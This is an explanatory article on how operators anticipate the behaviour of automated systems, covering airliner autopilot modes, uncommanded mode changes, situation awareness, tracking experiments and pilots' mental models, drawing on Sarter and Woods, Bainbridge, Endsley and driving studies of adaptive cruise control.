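# Anticipation in human-automation interaction: how operators predict what an automated system will do

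## What a supervisor of automation does

In human-automation interaction, anticipation means predicting what an automated system is about to do, early enough for the prediction to affect what the person in charge looks at or does. Pilots using an autopilot, staff in a power plant's control room, and drivers of cars that steer themselves all need to anticipate in this way. They are usually called operators, though many now control little by hand. Computers have taken over much of the moment-to-moment control of airliners and industrial plants, while people oversee the computers.

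Engineers call the work of supervising automation supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defined it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In the strict sense, a computer closes the control loop by itself, repeatedly reading sensors, comparing the readings with a target and acting on the difference. The human sets the target and changes it from time to time. The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Like the manager, the supervisor of an automated system sees the process mostly at second hand and cannot follow everything in it.

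The standard example of supervising automation is a crew flying an airliner on autopilot. Before departure the crew plan a route, a cruising altitude and speeds, then instruct the computers by typing the plan in. In the air they monitor, comparing what the aircraft does with what they asked for and making small adjustments. If a controller orders an unexpected turn, or something looks wrong, they intervene. Afterwards they use what they learned about the system's behaviour to plan the next flight. Sheridan and Hennessy found this cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning in all supervisory control. Supervisors make adjustments at very short intervals, give new instructions after an intervention at longer ones, and apply lessons to the next plan at the longest. A list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) also includes diagnosis, in which the supervisor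 works out what a problem is after noticing it and before intervening.

Supervising automation takes less physical effort but more mental effort. Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* describes modern flight decks as less physically demanding than older ones but highly demanding of planning, choosing between alternatives, and monitoring. US guidance quoted in the Federal Register (1999) calls for at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times.

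Sheridan and Hennessy call the ability to predict an action's consequences fundamental to the notion of control, whether a human or an automatic controller starts the action. In a supervisory system, they expect to find that ability in both the computer's internal model of the process and the operator's mental model, which is the operator's lasting knowledge of how the system works. Problems arise when the two models lead to different predictions, and on an airliner the difference usually involves modes.

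### The modes of an airliner

A mode is a state in which the automation follows a particular set of rules. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how pilots choose among modes on aircraft such as the Boeing 737-300. There are broadly two ways to do this.

The crew set long-term plans by typing a flight path into the flight management system through a keyboard and screen called the control display unit. They then engage lateral navigation and vertical navigation modes, and the computer works through the sequence of targets without further input. This suits cruise, where plans tend not to change. The crew use the mode control panel for short-term changes, for instance near an airport. They dial in a heading, altitude, airspeed or rate of climb and activate a matching mode, and the system reaches the target and holds it until somebody changes the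 target or the mode. A target has no effect unless a matching mode is active. In a simulator study, Sarter and Woods watched several pilots enter new targets without activating a mode, and the pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not respond.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to manufacturers, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), separates the flight management system, which plans the path and speeds, from the flight guidance system, which carries them out. The flight guidance system comprises the autopilot, the flight director (steering cues on the pilot's display) and automatic thrust control. Pilots and researchers often use "flight management system" for both systems together, as Sarter and Woods do.

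Automatic thrust control, or the autothrottle, makes modes hard to picture because an aircraft can hold its airspeed in two ways. It can vary engine thrust, or it can leave thrust alone and vary pitch, lowering the nose to speed up and raising it to slow down. Suppose the crew want to climb to 10,000 feet. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot uses pitch to hold the chosen rate of climb, and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the airspeed. In level change mode, the engines go to a climb setting, the autopilot uses pitch to hold the airspeed, and the rate of climb varies as a result. Although the target altitude and airspeed are the same in both modes, a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind will expect the wrong rate of climb, and will be wrong about whether airspeed or rate of climb will drop if the engines cannot produce enough thrust.

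Modes can also be active or armed. An active mode controls the aircraft now, while an armed mode is ready to take over once some condition holds. Before landing, pilots commonly arm the approach mode while the aircraft is still flying a fixed heading. When the aircraft meets the radio beam that leads to the runway, the system drops the heading and follows the beam without further input from the pilots. If the condition never arises, the old mode stays active. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, attributes the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983 partly to the pilots probably not recognising that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode.

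Crews see which modes are active and armed on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels that usually runs across the top of the main flight display. According to *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024), an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, training programmes teach pilots to check the strip after every selection instead of trusting the button they have just pressed. Colour often helps show a mode's status. In the system described in Garmin's manual *Flight Director Modes*, armed modes appear in white and active ones in green. When an armed mode becomes active, its label moves to the active field and appears in inverse colours for ten seconds.

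US law requires manufacturers of large airliners to indicate the flight guidance system's current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions between modes (eCFR, *Flight guidance system*, as of June 2026). The position of a selector switch is not a sufficient indication, because the mode can change while the switch stays where the pilot left it. Pilots must get a visual and audible warning if the autopilot disengages, and a caution if the autothrottle disengages. A mode change requires only an indication, which in practice can mean a few letters changing on a busy display.

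### Mode changes that nobody commanded

The example flight is now climbing in vertical speed mode, and three things could change the mode without a pilot asking for it at that moment.

The first outcome is success. As the aircraft nears 10,000 feet, the system enters altitude capture, reduces the rate of climb and then holds the altitude the crew chose. Every airline pilot expects this.

Some less familiar mode changes protect the aircraft. If the crew of a 737-300 select a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the airspeed falls, and at some point the system reverts from vertical speed mode to level change mode. It then uses pitch to protect the airspeed and stops holding the selected rate of climb, so the vertical rate can change dramatically with no action by the crew. Sarter and Woods used a questionnaire to collect descriptions of difficulties from pilots of this aircraft, and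 28 of the reports concerned uncommanded mode changes, most often this one. Because the questionnaire invited pilots to describe problems, the count suggests what they find hard to track but doesn't give a rate per flight.

A system can also lose the data that a mode depends on. According to the Garmin manual, the flight director then switches to a default mode for the affected axis, and a flashing amber label indicates the loss.

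A mode change that a pilot triggers without intending to is probably worse than any of these. Sarter and Woods give the example of the 1990 crash at Bangalore. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, pitch controls the airspeed, and the automation ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. Pilots could enter it in at least three ways. Two involved pulling a knob. The third was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, because the system was by then in an altitude acquisition phase and treated the new altitude differently. They infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the old target, expected no mode change, and so may not have looked for one. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, with the engines at idle and no time to recover.

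Cases like this led Sarter and Woods to the idea of mode awareness, which covers both knowing the active mode and knowing how the system will behave in it, now and next. Pilots need to know roughly when the annunciator will change so that they can look at the right label at the right time, without staring at it through the long stretches of a flight when very little changes. Barshi, a NASA researcher who also holds airline pilot ratings, illustrates this with a coffee machine. Someone supervising the machine overnight would need to know the order of its states, when the next transition was due and what might prevent it, and could then set an alarm for just before each transition.

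### The same job in a car

Much of the later evidence comes from driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the driver becomes a supervisor at Level 2, "partial driving automation". The car steers and controls its speed at the same time, typically by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must watch the road throughout and take over whenever necessary, whether or not the car gives a warning. At Level 3, the driver may attend to other things until the car requests a takeover. Barshi describes how manufacturers keep Level 2 drivers in their supervisory role, using devices such as sensors for hands on the steering wheel and cameras that detect eyes off the road. These check that the driver is present and looking, but not whether the driver knows what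 the car will do at the next bend. Unlike a pilot, the driver has usually had no formal training on the system.

### Wiener's questions

Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, studied early automated cockpits from the crew's point of view. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years' work with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. Sarter and Woods credit Wiener with his best-known contribution, the three questions that pilots most often ask on a highly automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add a fourth, about how the crew got into that mode. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises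 and "Going Sour" Accidents*, extend the list with complaints they heard from pilots, including the question of how to stop the machine.

Of the three questions "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?", only the last requires a prediction. The first concerns the present, and a well-designed annunciator can show most of the answer. The second concerns causes, such as an entry somebody made twenty minutes ago, a protection limit, or a rule in the software. Pilots can still ask both after the aircraft has begun to do something odd, which is typically when they do. The third is useful only if pilots ask it earlier, and no single instrument shows the answer. The armed modes and the programmed route give part of it. The rest depends on the system's rules and on conditions that have not arisen yet, such as whether the airspeed will drop far enough to trigger a reversion.

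Answering the other two questions helps with the third. A pilot who is wrong about the current mode can predict what follows from it only by luck. Working out why the last reversion happened makes a pilot more likely to anticipate the next one.

The Flight Safety Foundation gives pilots three similar questions: what did I tell the aircraft to do, is it doing it, and what did I plan for it to do next? The last question sounds like Wiener's but is easier, because it asks about the pilot's own plan, which the pilot can recall from memory. That plan correctly predicts what the aircraft will do only if the system is set up to carry it out. If Sarter and Woods are right about Bangalore, the pilot there had a plan, but the aircraft was in a mode that would not follow it.

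### What automation leaves to the operator

A few years before Wiener's study, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to doubt that a supervisor who cannot predict the system can cope by taking over when it goes wrong. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. Two of the ironies it describes are relevant to anticipation.

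A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person or to form a coherent job, and they include the abnormal cases. There was a reasonable argument for giving abnormal cases to people. Sheridan and Hennessy recorded the prevailing belief at the time that a human supervisor was far better than any computer at finding the best course in non-routine circumstances, partly because engineers could not write down equations and criteria for them. They also noted exceptions, such as nuclear plants, where automatic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities, for example by inserting control rods, and operators deal with the aftermath and with less threatening failures.

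The other irony is that the operator loses practice in the skills those cases demand. Bainbridge compared experienced and inexperienced operators moving a process to a new level by hand. Experienced operators take very few actions and the output moves smoothly to the target, while with inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. She argued that manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may have only a novice's skill when something goes wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. She could cite studies of the gap between experts and novices, but she had only reasoning, not measurements, to support the claim that experts lose their skill in automated plants.

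A practised operator knows in advance what an action will do, while one who is out of practice has to act, wait for the result, and then work out whether a strange reading means a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Bainbridge argues that knowledge, like skill, declines without practice, because people retrieve well only what they use often and because they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They therefore retain little from classroom teaching without practice.

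Operators who control a plant by hand also have a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a set of predictions and decisions about its current state. Some of them used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it up. A supervisor who has to take over in a hurry has not had time to do this.

In 1983, former manual operators were still at the controls of many automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants relied on skills the next generation would never acquire. As automation improves, operators need to step in less often, so they learn less from doing it. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in operator training.

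## What anticipation is and what it is not

Anticipation is forming a belief about a future event in time for the belief to change what the operator looks at or does. A pilot who expects a mode change and glances at the annunciator when it is due has anticipated the change. If the pilot only notices the change once it has happened, even within half a second, that is a fast reaction and not anticipation. The belief can also be wrong, as when a pilot expects the aircraft to level off at 10,000 feet but it is going to climb straight through.

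Operators have three kinds of event to anticipate, and one stretch of road can contain them all. Suppose a Level 2 car is following a lorry towards some roadworks. The driver might anticipate:

- the next action of automation that works as designed: if the lorry slows, the adaptive cruise control will brake to restore the gap;
- the course of the controlled process, which here means the movement of the car and the traffic around it: vehicles ahead of the lorry are bunching up, so the lorry will probably slow;
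- the point at which the automation will stop coping: temporary lane markings cross the old ones at the roadworks, and the lane centring may follow the wrong set.

Predicting the braking takes knowledge of the car's rules, predicting the lorry takes experience of traffic, and predicting trouble at the roadworks takes some idea of what the designers did not provide for. A driver can have one without the others. For example, someone with thirty years on the road and a week in this car may predict traffic very well but not know how late the car brakes. Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in before their shift to build a picture of the plant, were mostly preparing to predict the process, whereas Wiener's question "What will it do next?" is about the automation.

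Foreseeing some events requires two of these predictions at once. To foresee a Boeing 737-300 reverting from vertical speed mode to level change mode, a pilot has to predict that the airspeed will fall and also know the rule that a low airspeed triggers. The reversion is a designed action because the system has a rule for that condition, though it may look as if the automation can no longer do its job. At a system limit, such as the crossed lane markings, the system has no suitable rule, though nothing in it is broken.

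### Projection and the three levels of situation awareness

The closest established idea is projection, which comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley. In 1988 she defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of the environment within a span of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Researchers call these Levels 1, 2 and 3. In the climbing 737, a pilot at Level 1 sees the vertical speed label and the airspeed reading. At Level 2 the pilot understands that the airspeed is dropping because the engines cannot sustain the climb. At Level 3 the pilot expects the reversion.

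Projection covers the whole situation, including weather and other aircraft, whereas anticipation in supervisory work concerns the automation and the process it controls. Anticipation must also come early enough to act on. A pilot who works out the reversion a moment before it happens has projected correctly, but too late to use the result. *Situational Awareness*, an explanatory page from IEEE, describes projection as predicting how a situation will evolve if nobody acts, but supervisors often need to know what will happen if they do act. In Sarter and Woods's account of Bangalore, for example, the pilot needed to predict what selecting a lower altitude would do.

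Anticipation is separate from the decision that follows it. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, distinguishes awareness from decision, choice and action, and the same distinction is useful here. A driver can foresee that the car will mishandle the roadworks, have plenty of time to respond, and still choose badly.

Endsley's account has drawn much criticism, some of it about whether projection is a separate stage. IEEE gives the sequential reading, in which a pilot perceives, then comprehends, then projects. Each level depends on those below it, so a misread sensor leads to a wrong understanding and then to a flawed projection. But a pilot who knows that vertical speed mode is active and what it does already has much of the prediction. Predictions also guide perception, since a pilot who expects a mode change looks for it.

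In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that her critics' objections rest on misunderstandings of the model. One, she says, is the idea that the levels are steps in a fixed order. She intends them as a ranking, in which someone who can project has the best awareness, followed by someone who only understands the present, and then by someone who has only read the data. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, an introductory web page, explains the levels in the same way. Wickens agrees with Endsley about the misreadings and also singles out Level 3 as important and difficult.

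Her own classification of errors gives some support to each side. As reproduced in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, it has a separate category for wrong projections, so a person can understand the present and still get the future wrong. But it lists a missing or incomplete mental model as a cause of both faulty comprehension and faulty projection, as one would expect if people use the same knowledge for both. The ranking is therefore easier to defend than the sequence, though anticipation can be defined without either.

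Other critics say the model treats awareness as an internal copy of the outside world and gives the environment little role beyond supplying what is copied. They would study the crew and their instruments as one system and treat awareness as a product of that whole system. Endsley answers that her model includes a feedback loop in which people gather information and act on their surroundings. She also denies that a display can be aware of anything, so in her view information that nobody has taken in does not count as situation awareness.

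If neither pilot has read an armed-mode label, then on Endsley's view the crew are unaware of the coming mode change. They also don't anticipate it, because anticipation is defined as requiring an operator's belief. But the critics are right that studying only the pilots' minds would miss why they never formed that belief. The reason may have more to do with where the label is and what else is on the screen.

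The same critics worry about how courts and accident investigators use the term "situation awareness". They cite an operator who went to prison after prosecutors argued that he had neglected a duty to maintain it. Blaming operators for a "failure to anticipate" could do similar harm, since almost any event looks foreseeable once it has happened.

### Extrapolation, expectation, planning and trust

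The simplest way to predict is to extend the current trend, which works as long as no rule interrupts it. If an aircraft is climbing through 9,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute, extrapolation puts it at 11,000 feet a minute later, but with 10,000 feet selected and altitude capture working, it will be at 10,000. Endsley's classification lists "over-projection of current trends" as a separate error. Automation makes this error more likely because many of its actions change the trend.

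An expectation counts as anticipation only when it can guide what a person does. A passenger with a route map may know as well as the captain that the aircraft will turn at the next waypoint. The captain is anticipating the turn, because he or she can check that it happens on time and take over if it doesn't. The passenger merely expects it, having no way to intervene.

Anticipation is only part of planning. The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc's review *Planning in dynamic situations* treats abstraction and anticipation as the main ingredients of planning. Abstraction lets a flight crew think of "the descent" without listing every control input, and anticipation lets them predict the conditions they will meet on the way down. Hoc adds that for supervisors, a plan is only one possible means of keeping the situation under control. An operator can also anticipate without planning, as when a driver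 realizes that an automated car is about to brake and lets it.

Trust is a readiness to rely on the system, and an operator can have it without predicting what the system will do. A driver may let the car steer through a bend without being able to say what path it will take. Another may distrust the car there because they know exactly what it will do.

*Anticipatory Human-Machine Interaction* (Borst, Bulling and colleagues, 2022) surveys the reverse field, in which machines predict what people will do.

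### Poulton's tracking experiments

The idea that people anticipate in distinct ways goes back to research on tracking, in which a person moves a control to keep a cursor on a moving target. The Cambridge psychologist Christopher Poulton studied it in the 1950s. Tracking makes anticipation measurable because there is a known delay between seeing the target move and moving the hand. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, put the plausible minimum at about 100 milliseconds. When a target moves irregularly, people trail it by roughly 180 to 200 milliseconds. When it moves in a regular wave, the lag shrinks and may vanish, so they cannot simply be reacting to each error as they see it.

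Poulton separated two sources of this advantage. In receptor anticipation, which later researchers usually call preview, a person can see the target's path in advance, as a driver sees the road ahead. In perceptual anticipation, nothing ahead is visible, but the person has learned the regularities in the target's movement. Poulton also distinguished course anticipation, based on the longer pattern, from speed anticipation, based only on the target's current speed. Pew (1974), in *Human Perceptual-Motor Performance*, discusses another of Poulton's terms, effector anticipation, which is a person's knowledge of how their own limbs and the machine will respond to a command. Pew's example is a racing driver who knows what a given turn of the wheel will do at each speed.

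Each of these has a counterpart in supervising automation, although the supervisor works over minutes where the tracker works over fractions of a second.

| Kind of anticipation | In tracking | In supervising automation |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Seeing the target's path ahead | Reading the armed modes and the programmed route |
| Course anticipation | Knowing the target's pattern | Knowing from rules or experience which mode follows which |
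| Speed anticipation | Extending the target's present motion | Extending the present trend in altitude or temperature |
| Effector anticipation | Knowing how the hand and the control respond | Knowing what the aircraft will do once a mode is selected |

What people can see affects what they learn. A compensatory display shows only the gap between target and cursor, while a pursuit display shows the target and cursor themselves. Pew reports that with a pursuit display, people following a fairly fast wave (above about 0.75 cycles per second) spotted the pattern almost immediately. They stopped correcting individual errors, generated a wave of their own and adjusted its timing to match. With a compensatory display, people needed substantial practice even for slower waves. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroscience Perspectives on Adaptive Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, complain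 that research has concentrated on compensatory tracking although it is the exception in human control. A supervisor who has only a deviation alarm is in much the same position as a person with a compensatory display.

People still need to check a learned pattern against the target they are following. Pew cites studies in which experimenters switched off the target once people had synchronised their movements with it, and those movements began to drift within five to ten seconds. According to Pew, people always correct errors while generating the pattern.

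The comparison with tracking is limited because a previewed path always arrives, whereas an armed mode may never take over. Supervisors also get far less practice, since a pilot can go a long time between mode reversions while a tracker may meet the same pattern every minute. In *Anticipation and timing in human motor performance*, Schmidt found evidence that people can learn to anticipate but forget a substantial amount over intervals of up to five months. He reviewed the timing of movements, so his findings only suggest what happens to a pilot's knowledge of modes.

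### Hard cases

A correct prediction can come from a wrong mental model. A pilot might believe that the autopilot obeys the altitude limits in the programmed route in every mode. Predictions based on this belief would be correct on most flights but wrong in the open descent mode of the Bangalore aircraft, which ignores those limits. The correct predictions still count as anticipation, since the pilot formed them in time to act on them, but they are weak evidence that the pilot understands the system. An instructor could test that understanding only by asking about a case in which the right and wrong models lead to different predictions.

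Another difficult case is a correct prediction that comes with no time or means to act. Operators in a nuclear plant may foresee that the automatic safeguards are about to insert the control rods and have no part in the insertion. This is still anticipation, because they can prepare for what follows. If the Bangalore crew foresaw the impact in their last ten seconds and called for thrust, they also met the definition, because the belief changed what they did even though nothing could save the aircraft. A prediction that comes too late to be useful therefore still counts as anticipation, unless it comes too late to affect even where the operator looks.

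Habits are the most awkward case, because a habit can fit the system's behaviour without the operator thinking about the system. A driver whose car always slows for the same exit may come to move a foot towards the pedal there every day. Tracking experiments show that such learning can go largely unnoticed. Pew and a colleague had people follow a one-minute signal whose middle twenty seconds were always the same while the rest changed at random, without telling them about the repetition. After eleven hour-long sessions, their error was 15% lower on the repeated part than on the rest, and after sixteen it was 28% lower, but they had only a vague idea why they were doing better. According to Schmidt's review, anticipated responses become automatic with considerable practice, which leaves people free to do something else.

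Well-timed behaviour may not require a learned pattern. Parker and colleagues fitted two simple models to 28 people's tracking of a moving target with a cursor. One model corrected the gap between the cursor and the target's position. The other first shifted the target's position forward according to its speed, then corrected the gap. When the target moved in a regular wave, the speed-based model matched people's movements better whenever the assumed delay was longer than 120 milliseconds, even though it contains no information about the wave's shape. For irregular targets, it did better only at delays above 300 milliseconds, so people probably do not use speed in this way to track them.

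By the definition, the driver's habit is anticipation only if a belief goes with it. Whether an unconscious expectation counts as a belief is partly a choice of words, but the difference between expectation and habit matters in practice. If a software update stops the car slowing at that exit, a driver who expected it to slow can compare what the car does with that expectation. A driver with only the habit may move a foot to the pedal as usual and not notice the change until the exit is too close. Researchers cannot tell these drivers apart by their foot movements when the car slows as usual.

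Finally, an operator may expect something to go wrong without being able to say what. This unease can change behaviour, for example by making a pilot scan the instruments more often. But it is closer to alertness than to anticipation, because the operator has no specific event in mind and so cannot check the expectation at a particular moment or prepare a particular response. An expectation needs only a little more detail to count as anticipation. A driver who thinks the car will have trouble at the roadworks knows where to look and can have both hands on the wheel by then, even without knowing whether the car will swerve, brake or hand back control.

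## Mental models: the knowledge from which operators predict

To predict what an automated system will do next, an operator has to work out what state it is in, recall the rule that applies in that state, and use the rule to derive the next state. Suppose a 737 is climbing through 9,000 feet in vertical speed mode with 10,000 feet selected. The pilot reads the mode, altitude and target from the displays, and remembers that the system levels the aircraft off as it nears the selected altitude. The pilot can then predict that the climb will soon slow and the mode label will change to altitude capture.

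The pilot reads the current altitude from the displays but has to recall the rule from memory. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) call what an operator reads from the interface explicit knowledge, and describe mental model knowledge as a collection of inferences the operator knows how to make. In their example, a driver sees 40 mph on the speedometer just after passing a 25 mph sign. She knows that speeding can lead to a ticket, so she concludes that she is at risk of one.

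Combining the two gives the operator a situation model, a picture of the present case. The 737 pilot's mental model stays much the same from one flight to the next, while the situation model changes during the flight. An error in either model can lead to a wrong prediction, but the two kinds of error need different remedies. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is in level change mode when it is in vertical speed mode has a wrong situation model, and can correct it by looking at the annunciator. Another look won't help a pilot who reads the annunciator correctly but has an incomplete mental model and doesn't know that low airspeed triggers a reversion.

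The cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote in 1983 that people's mental models of the devices they use are incomplete, that people forget details they have not used for a while, and that they confuse similar devices. Moses and Shamo add that nobody could have a complete model of a system of typical size, because it can behave in too many ways under too many conditions.

A model can be incomplete and still work. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, described operators' models as simplified copies that merge states that are distinct in the machine. For example, a driver can think of an automatic gearbox as being "in drive" without knowing which gear it is in. Merging causes wrong predictions only when the merged states lead to different results for the operator.

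### A takeoff rule that changes at 64 knots

The 737-300 has two states during takeoff that pilots easily think of as one. The autothrottle sets engine thrust by moving the thrust levers, and the rule it follows depends on the aircraft's speed.

The pilot starts the takeoff by pushing the thrust levers forward and pressing a button. The autothrottle then enters a mode labelled N1, after the engine speed that pilots use as a measure of thrust, and moves the levers to the takeoff setting. At 64 knots the label changes to THR HOLD, for "throttle hold". The autothrottle stops moving the levers, and the pilot can reposition them by hand.

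| | Below 64 knots | At 64 knots and above |
|---|---|---|
| Mode label | N1 | THR HOLD |
| Action of the autothrottle | Drives the levers to takeoff thrust | Leaves the levers where they are |
| Result if the pilot pulls the levers back and lets go | The levers move forward again | The levers stay back |
| How to cut thrust | Disconnect the autothrottle, then pull the levers back | Pull the levers back |

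Suppose the crew need to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. A pilot who knows the full rule can reason that the autothrottle is in N1 mode below 64 knots, so the levers will move forward again once released. The pilot therefore disconnects the autothrottle first. A pilot whose model has only one takeoff state pulls the levers back and reaches for the brakes, and the engines return to takeoff thrust while the pilot is trying to stop.

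### Twenty pilots on a flight to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods included this case in their simulator study. They tested 20 airline pilots, of whom 14 had flown the 737-300 in service, with an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six had almost finished their simulator training for it. Each pilot flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a trainer with working instruments but no motion. An instructor in the other seat played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer behind them recorded what the pilot did.

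Sarter and Woods planned the events of the flight to probe weak points that their earlier research had suggested. Some events were tasks, such as joining a new route. Others were questions about what the system would do next, which they mostly asked in quiet moments without stopping the simulation. The pilots therefore had the instruments in front of them when they answered, as they would in flight.

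Just before takeoff, each pilot had to say how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling the throttles back, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention the autothrottle. When Sarter and Woods asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised they had left it out. Two more were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubt that these two would have held the levers in a real takeoff, since a pilot who does not expect them to move has no reason to do so.

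The three pilots who corrected themselves knew about the autothrottle but did not think of it when they needed it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but not apply. These three might well have passed a written test on the autothrottle. Sarter and Woods counted another 13 pilots who did not understand how it behaves during takeoff, so a reminder would not have been enough for them.

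The pilots also had to predict the mode labels that would appear during the takeoff roll. Five expected both N1 and THR HOLD, 12 named only one of them, and three named neither. Near the end of the flight, Sarter and Woods asked about go-around mode, which flies the aircraft away from the runway if the crew break off a landing. It becomes available below 2,000 feet. Five pilots knew this, and eight knew only that it depended on height. Four had no idea, and three thought it became available when the aircraft picked up the glideslope, the radio beam that guides its descent to the runway.

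Fewer than six of the same pilots had any difficulty with standard tasks such as changing the route or building a holding pattern. The group could operate the system well in ordinary conditions but could not predict much of what it would do in other conditions.

The study cannot show how often predictions fail on ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods chose awkward cases. The pilots also described the aborted takeoff rather than performing it. While performing it, some might have noticed the levers moving and recovered, but they would have been reacting to the movement instead of anticipating it.

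### How experience simplifies a model

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results*, tried to work out why experienced pilots have these particular gaps. He began by writing down the rules for when four of the 737's vertical modes arm, engage or disengage. He found 44, and estimated that the whole autopilot had more than a hundred. The operations manual was incomplete and in places wrong, so even a pilot who had memorised it would not have had a complete model. To find the rules, Javaux also had to use a maintenance manual, interview instructors and an engineer, and run simulator sessions.

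One possibility was that pilots struggle with the most complicated rules. Javaux measured complexity as the average number of conditions a pilot has to check before knowing whether a rule applies. One rule has three conditions that must all hold. The pilot always checks the first, checks the second only if the first holds, and checks the third only if both hold. If each condition holds half the time, the average is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25, or 1.75 checks.

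This measure gave high scores to three rules that do cause trouble, but it could not predict which parts of a rule pilots would forget. The calculation treats a condition as equally likely to hold or fail, whereas in flight some conditions almost always hold. Javaux proposed that how often a condition holds is a major cause of the gaps.

The altitude hold switch makes the aircraft level off at its current height, but it does not work while the aircraft is following the glideslope. Pilots engage altitude hold several times on a normal flight and are almost never on the glideslope when they do. In Javaux's account, a condition that is almost always met drops out of the rule pilots remember, which becomes "press the switch and the aircraft levels off". If a controller asks for a level-off late in the approach, a pilot with this shorter rule may press the switch repeatedly with no effect. Sarter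 and Woods's results fit this explanation, since five of their 20 pilots expected to get out of approach mode by engaging another vertical mode, such as altitude hold.

Javaux distinguishes how often a condition holds from how often pilots encounter the rule. Pilots remember a rarely used rule only weakly and tend to fill the gap by generalising from similar rules. In several modes, a climbing 737 levels off when it nears the selected altitude. In go-around mode, it does so only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the mode engaged and the trim of the tail surface is within limits. Go-arounds are rare, and both conditions usually hold when one happens. A pilot may therefore assume the usual rule applies and fail to check when the aircraft is about to climb through the selected altitude.

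The takeoff case has a similar history. According to Javaux, pilots usually train for aborted takeoffs at high speed, because those are the most dangerous. Pulling the levers back is enough at high speed, so the training gives pilots repeated practice with a rule that fails below 64 knots.

Javaux called his results preliminary. He relied on instructors' estimates of how often each condition occurs, and was partly explaining errors he already knew about, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. He also predicted some difficulties nobody had reported, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena later confirmed them.

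One of Sarter and Woods's findings is harder to fit into Javaux's account. He describes the reversion from vertical speed mode to level change mode as so rare that some pilots do not know it exists. Yet nine of the 14 experienced pilots, and none of the six new ones, could say what would happen if they chose too steep a climb in vertical speed mode. Experience seems to have added this rule to the experienced pilots' models. Pilots in Sarter and Woods's earlier survey described this reversion more often than any other uncommanded mode change, so it may be less rare than Javaux thought.

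### Why routine success leaves the gaps in place

A pilot can complete a thousand successful level-offs without learning what the altitude hold switch will do on the glideslope, because the shortened rule and the full one predict the same result each time. Pilots can also avoid the cases that would expose a gap in their knowledge. Sarter and Woods found that pilots become skilled with only some of the available modes and rely on a few familiar methods. This makes the work more manageable, and a pilot can fly that way for years. When the system does something unexpected, the displays may give little sign of the cause, so the pilot may notice the behavior without learning which rule produced it, or may not notice it at all.

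As a result, pilots may not know where the gaps in their knowledge are. "I never knew that I did not know this," one told Sarter and Woods after the flight. The pilots, particularly those with experience of the aircraft, had more problems, and more serious ones, than Sarter and Woods had expected from earlier surveys. This suggests that surveys understate gaps in mental models, since people cannot report a gap they are unaware of.

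### How drivers' models of cruise control change

Sarter and Woods tested each pilot once, so they could only infer how the gaps developed. Two studies of adaptive cruise control followed the same drivers over several weeks.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied 51 drivers in three groups. One group read a correct description of the system, one read a description that left out its problems, and one read about problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, with the same cruise control. Questionnaires showed that the groups' mental models converged towards that of the correctly informed drivers. Drivers who had not been told about the problems learned of them by encountering them, while those who expected imaginary problems gradually stopped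 expecting them.

The drivers also worked on a visual task throughout. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, uses their pace on this task as a sign of what they expected, on the reasoning that a driver who foresees trouble will look at the road more. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations that the system might not handle. Drivers who had read nothing about the system's problems did less of the task in these situations only on later drives, after they had experienced a problem.

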